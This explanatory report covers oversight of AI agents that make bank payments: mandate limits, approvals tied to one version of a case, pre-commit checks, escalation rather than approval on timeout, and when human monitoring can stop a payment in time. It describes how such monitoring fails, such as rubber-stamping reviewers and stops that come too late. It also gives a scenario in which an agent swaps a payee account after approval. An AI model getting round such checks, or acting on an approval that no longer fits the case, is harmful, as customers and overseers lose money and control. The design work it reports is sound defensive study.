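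An agent often acts for more than one person at once. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a bank's agent that helps a customer-service employee carry out a customer's request. The agent should be allowed to take only those actions that the customer has authorised, that the employee is permitted to take and that the task requires.

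Suppose the customer allows household bills of up to $2,000, the employee may send at most $1,000, and the task is to pay a $140 electricity bill. The only action the agent may then take is to pay the electricity company $140. The review screen should show this combined result, because a reviewer who has to look up three separate permissions may check only one.

Payment companies are developing standard ways to record such authority. Google's Agentic Payment Protocol specifies the authority for checkout and for payment, and links both to evidence for use in disputes (Kurz, Alidemi and Schmidt, 2026, *Accountable AI Delegation in Banking*). MAS plans a "Know Your Agent" protocol to help banks deal with their customers' agents. Banks currently know little about these agents' identities or mandates, according to the Business Times.

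Companies differ on who pays when an agent makes a mistake. In April 2026 American Express made a liability commitment that covers purchases by agents, while some banks are changing their user agreements to make customers responsible. A firm that bears the loss has more reason to pay for human reviewers.

### Two payments with the same record

Even a payment that stays within its mandate may have been handled in a way the bank never authorised. Kurz and colleagues show this with a payment of 60 units about which one fact is still uncertain. The bank can settle the question in two ways, and either would meet the deadline of 8 units of time:

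| Method | Delay | Staff effort |
|---|---|---|
| Fast check | 2 | 4 |
| Clarification | 6 | 1 |

A bank that puts customers first would choose the fast check, while one that puts its own costs first would choose clarification. In the example, the software receives the cost-first rule, so it chooses clarification. Favourable evidence arrives at time 6, a reviewer renews the approval at time 7, and the bank commits the payment at time 10.

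The bank may have authorised the cost-first rule, or it may have authorised the customer-first rule and somebody reversed it when passing it to the software. A record of the amount, time and outcome would be the same in both cases. If the rule was reversed, the customer waited four units longer than the bank intended, and a reviewer looking for wrong payments would find none.

The software followed its instructions in both histories, and a reviewer can confirm this from the rule it applied and the facts it had. To check whether those instructions were right, the reviewer also needs the priority the bank had authorised at the time and any approved changes to it. Kurz and colleagues reversed the priority in 32 distinct test situations. The choice of method changed in four of them, and the software followed the reversed rule every time.

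The evidence record for an agent's payment therefore has to contain more than the usual parts. Kurz and colleagues would include

- both the authorised rule and the rule the software applied;
- the options and evidence available when it chose, and the reason for the choice;
- the version of the agent's configuration;
- the result of each check made just before payment, and the order of any changes around that time;
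- the money reserved for the payment and for possible losses.

For some events, the record needs to show both when the event happened and when the system recorded it. If a manager withdraws a mandate at 10:00 and the system records the withdrawal at 10:05, a payment made at 10:02 looks proper or improper depending on which time the reviewer sees.

The version of the agent is harder to preserve than it sounds. Han points out that an outside provider can update the language model while the bank's own settings stay the same, and that fixing the model's version doesn't preserve everything else that the provider runs around it. Han calls the resulting shortfall the verifiability gap:

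gap = max(0, verification required − verification available)

An agent with more authority needs more verification, so a record that was good enough when the agent only recommended payments may not be enough once it makes them itself. Han recommends that the bank reauthorise the agent whenever its model, the arrangement of its parts or the available evidence changes materially.

### Approval for one version of a case

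A reviewer approves a payment based on the facts available at the time. Suppose a reviewer approves a $4,800 payment to a supplier's account at 10:00, and at 10:20 the agent reads a new e-mail and replaces the account number. If the system ties the approval only to the case number, the payment goes to an account the reviewer has never seen.

Kurz and colleagues tie each approval to the request, the amount, the mandate, the policy, the agent's configuration and the state of the evidence, and give it an expiry time. If any of these changes materially, the approval becomes invalid and the case returns to a reviewer. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) also ties the approval to the payment system and to a single-use number, so that one approval can't release two payments. A 2018 EU regulation already applies a simpler version to customers, whose authentication is valid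 only for a particular amount and payee.

The agent shouldn't control the payment after approval either. According to PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break*, finance directors are moving approval outside the agent and separating the powers to request, approve and execute a payment. This extends the maker-checker rule by also separating execution. Software can verify that the approver is eligible and independent, as *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* notes, but it can't replace the approver's judgement.

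Approving a specific version of an action creates extra work, because a material change requires another review. If one case in ten changes materially after each review, the average case needs 1/0.9 = 1.11 reviews, or 11% more work. This would put a team already at 95% utilisation over capacity. A firm should therefore decide in advance which changes require another review. A new bank account obviously does, but a corrected spelling in the payment reference probably doesn't.

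### The check just before payment

The conditions for a payment can change even when nothing in its own case has. Kurz and colleagues give the example of two payments of 40 units under a shared limit of 70. A reviewer could properly approve both, since each fits the limit on its own, but together they total 80. The bank therefore has to check the remaining limit and reserve the money in a single step when it commits a payment. Otherwise, the other payment can use up the limit between the check and the reservation.

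The same check covers authority. If the withdrawal of a mandate takes effect before the bank commits the payment, the payment goes on hold. If the bank committed the payment first, the payment is valid, even if the confirmation arrives after the withdrawal.

Kurz and colleagues also have the bank check that it could cover its losses if payments went wrong. Comparing total funds with total possible losses can be misleading, because some funds may cover only certain payments. Suppose that the bank could lose 4 units on existing payments and 6 on a new one. It has 4 units in a general fund and 6 in a fund that covers only the existing payments. Its funds match the possible losses of 10 units, but only the general fund can cover the new payment, and it is 2 units short. Reviewers can't be expected to work this out for each payment, so the check is a good task for software.

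### Why a timeout must not count as approval

In Kurz and colleagues' design, each held payment has a responsible person and a deputy, a permitted next step, and deadlines for the review and for telling the customer. If the review deadline passes, the case moves up to someone else and is not approved by default.

A firm in a hurry may be tempted to do the opposite and release any payment that nobody has reviewed within 30 minutes. The waiting-time model from the earlier section gives an idea of what would happen. With one reviewer, random arrivals and reviews that average 5 minutes, these shares of payments would go out unread:

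| Utilisation | Payments released unread |
|---|---|
| 80% | 6% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 110% | 17% |

Here utilisation counts the work needed to review every arriving case. At 110% the queue would normally grow without limit, but the timeout keeps removing cases from it. A manager who watched only the length of the queue would miss the overload. Similarly, at U.S. Bank the limit on alerts hid the shortage of investigators.

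Holding everything until someone reviews it prevents invalid payments but can leave customers waiting indefinitely, so Kurz and colleagues would measure unresolved cases and the time to a decision along with wrongful releases. Cases also have to reach a supervisor early enough for the supervisor to act. On Pix, escalating a case one minute before the transfer settles would achieve little.

When the bank has sent a payment but doesn't know whether it arrived, sending it again could pay the supplier twice, and releasing the reserved money could let the bank exceed its limit. The bank should keep the money reserved until it finds out what happened, and use the same internal request number for every attempt.

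### What the tests covered

Kurz and colleagues ran their rules as a program on constructed cases. They compared its decisions with a separately written reference program, and also tried some shortcuts that a bank might take:

| Question | Cases | Errors with current data | Errors with a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| May this payment still go out? | 144 | 0 | 23 wrongful releases and 1 wrongful hold when the program reused an earlier check |
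| What should happen to two competing payments? | 624 | 0 | 362 when it reused the whole earlier check, 188 when it reused only the checks on money |
| Can the bank cover the possible losses? | 576 | 0 | 69 wrongful approvals when it pooled all the funds |

The 23 wrongful releases came from 123 histories in which the payment should have stayed on hold. That 19% rate does not measure how often a real bank would make this mistake, because the researchers chose the cases to include changes at awkward moments. The zeros are also limited evidence, since the same team wrote the rules and the reference program, and a mistake in the rules would appear in both. Also, in 56 of the 624 cases, payments ended up above the limit even with current data, because the limit fell after the bank had committed them.

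No reviewers took part in these tests, so we don't know whether staff can use the records or act in time. Fifteen people answered a survey about a held payment. Their median rating was 90 out of 100 for usefulness but 72 for how easy staff would find the process, and all 15 wanted a fuller explanation of shared resources, loss coverage and customer communication. The survey was small and recorded only what people expected from a described scenario.

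Kurz and colleagues suggest a better test using the two histories of the 60-unit payment. Some reviewers would see only the transaction log, and others would see the full linked records. Those with only the log should answer that they can't tell from the evidence whether the bank authorised the priority. The test would therefore also catch reviewers who are confident without good reason, whom a test with only "correct" and "incorrect" payments might miss.

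### Approving everything or approving above a limit

The simplest policy is to have a person approve every action. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns customers that this tires reviewers and leads to rubber-stamped approvals, and advises matching the review to the risk. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) also favors oversight based on risk. Neither source reports an experiment, but a calculation shows how much reviewer time approving every action can take.

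Suppose that 1,000 of the invented company's 10,000 daily payments exceed $1,000. Fifty payments are bad, of which 20 are above $1,000 and average $5,000, and 30 are below $1,000 and average $200. Reviewers catch half of the bad payments they see and cost $60 an hour, or $2 per review.

| | Review everything | Review payments above $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews a day | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Bad payments among them | 50 | 20 |
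| Value of bad payments stopped | $53,000 | $50,000 |
| Hours | 333 | 33 |
| Cost | $20,000 | $2,000 |

Reviewing the small payments costs another $18,000 a day and prevents another $3,000 in losses. One small payment in 300 is bad and reviewers catch half of them, so stopping one bad payment takes 600 reviews, which cost $1,200 and prevent an average loss of $200. For large payments, it takes 100 reviews, which cost $200 and prevent an average loss of $5,000. The table assumes the same catch rate under both policies, which favors full review because people tend to miss a larger share of bad cases when they are rarer.

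The result would be different if the agent made many more small mistakes. If there were 300 bad payments below the limit, averaging $600 each, reviewing them would stop $90,000 a day. An agent that misreads one invoice template can easily produce that many, because it will repeat the error on every invoice that uses the template. A limit on single payments should therefore come with a limit on the total, like the shared limit in Kurz and colleagues' design.

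Criteria other than amount can also justify human review. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* requires explicit approval for irreversible actions with serious consequences. Changing a supplier's bank details moves no money, but every later payment to that supplier depends on it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* also proposes reviewing some actions when the agent is suspiciously confident in an ambiguous situation, so the agent's confidence is a poor basis for deciding what to refer.

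*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which deals with agents that run commands and edit files, argues that referring too many actions to human reviewers can make the system less safe because reviewers tire. This agrees with the simple calculation in the section on assigning cases, where referring more than half of the cases increased the total number of errors. Both are models, and neither shows at what point more referrals start to do harm when people review payments.

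Keeping one reviewer on duty at all hours takes 168 hours a week, or about five employees at 35 productive hours each, even if only a few cases arrive each night. The company could hold payments above the limit until morning unless they are urgent, and let the agent continue with the rest.

### When monitoring can work

Under monitoring, the agent acts without prior approval while a person watches and can stop it. Kurz and colleagues accept this only if the person currently has the power to stop the payment, is available and has enough information. There must also be enough time:

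detection + notification + assessment + stopping ≤ T − t

Here t is the time of the event that calls for a stop, and T is the time when the bank commits the payment. If the two sides are equal, the stop works only if it finishes before the commitment, so in practice a bank needs a margin.

Even if the average time needed to stop a payment is shorter than the time the bank holds it, some stops will come too late. Suppose the bank holds each payment for ten minutes. Detection, notification and stopping take one minute in total, and assessment takes four minutes on average, including the wait for a free reviewer, so the average total is five minutes. If assessment times follow an exponential distribution, about 11% of stops will still come too late. To make 99% of stops in time, the bank would have to hold payments for about 19 minutes.

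If payments settle within seconds and the bank can't hold them, no person can meet this condition, and only an automatic block will stop the payment in question. The person can still stop the agent from making more. The loss until then is roughly

payments per minute × reaction time × average amount

If an agent makes seven payments a minute, averaging $400 each, and a reviewer takes five minutes to react, about 35 payments worth $14,000 go out before the reviewer steps in. A company that can tolerate a loss of only $4,000 could limit the agent to two payments a minute if its reviewers cannot react faster.

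Assessing an alert can be the slowest step. During Citigroup's mistaken share sale, the monitoring desk received alerts within seconds but didn't work out what they meant, so a faster alarm would have made almost no difference. Kurz and colleagues conclude that a firm must observe its staff detecting, handing over and stopping payments under a normal workload to know whether the condition holds.

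### What an approval rate can show

Banks don't appear to have published how often their reviewers approve payments proposed by AI agents, and the figure would be hard to interpret. If 0.5% of proposed payments are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of all payments, a reviewer who catches half of the bad ones approves 99.75%, and a reviewer who approves everything without reading it approves 100%. The bank doesn't know the true share of bad payments, so it can't tell from a 99.75% approval rate whether the reviewer is careless or the agent is proposing fewer bad payments than expected.

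A long run of approvals is more informative when bad payments are more common. If 0.5% of payments are bad, even a perfect reviewer has an 8% chance of finding none to refuse among 500. Among payments above the company's limit, where 2% are bad, the chance is about one in 24,000. A reviewer who approves 500 of those in a row has almost certainly approved a bad one, unless the agent has improved. Adding a few dozen payments known to be bad to the queue would help to show whether the reviewer is missing them or the agent has improved.
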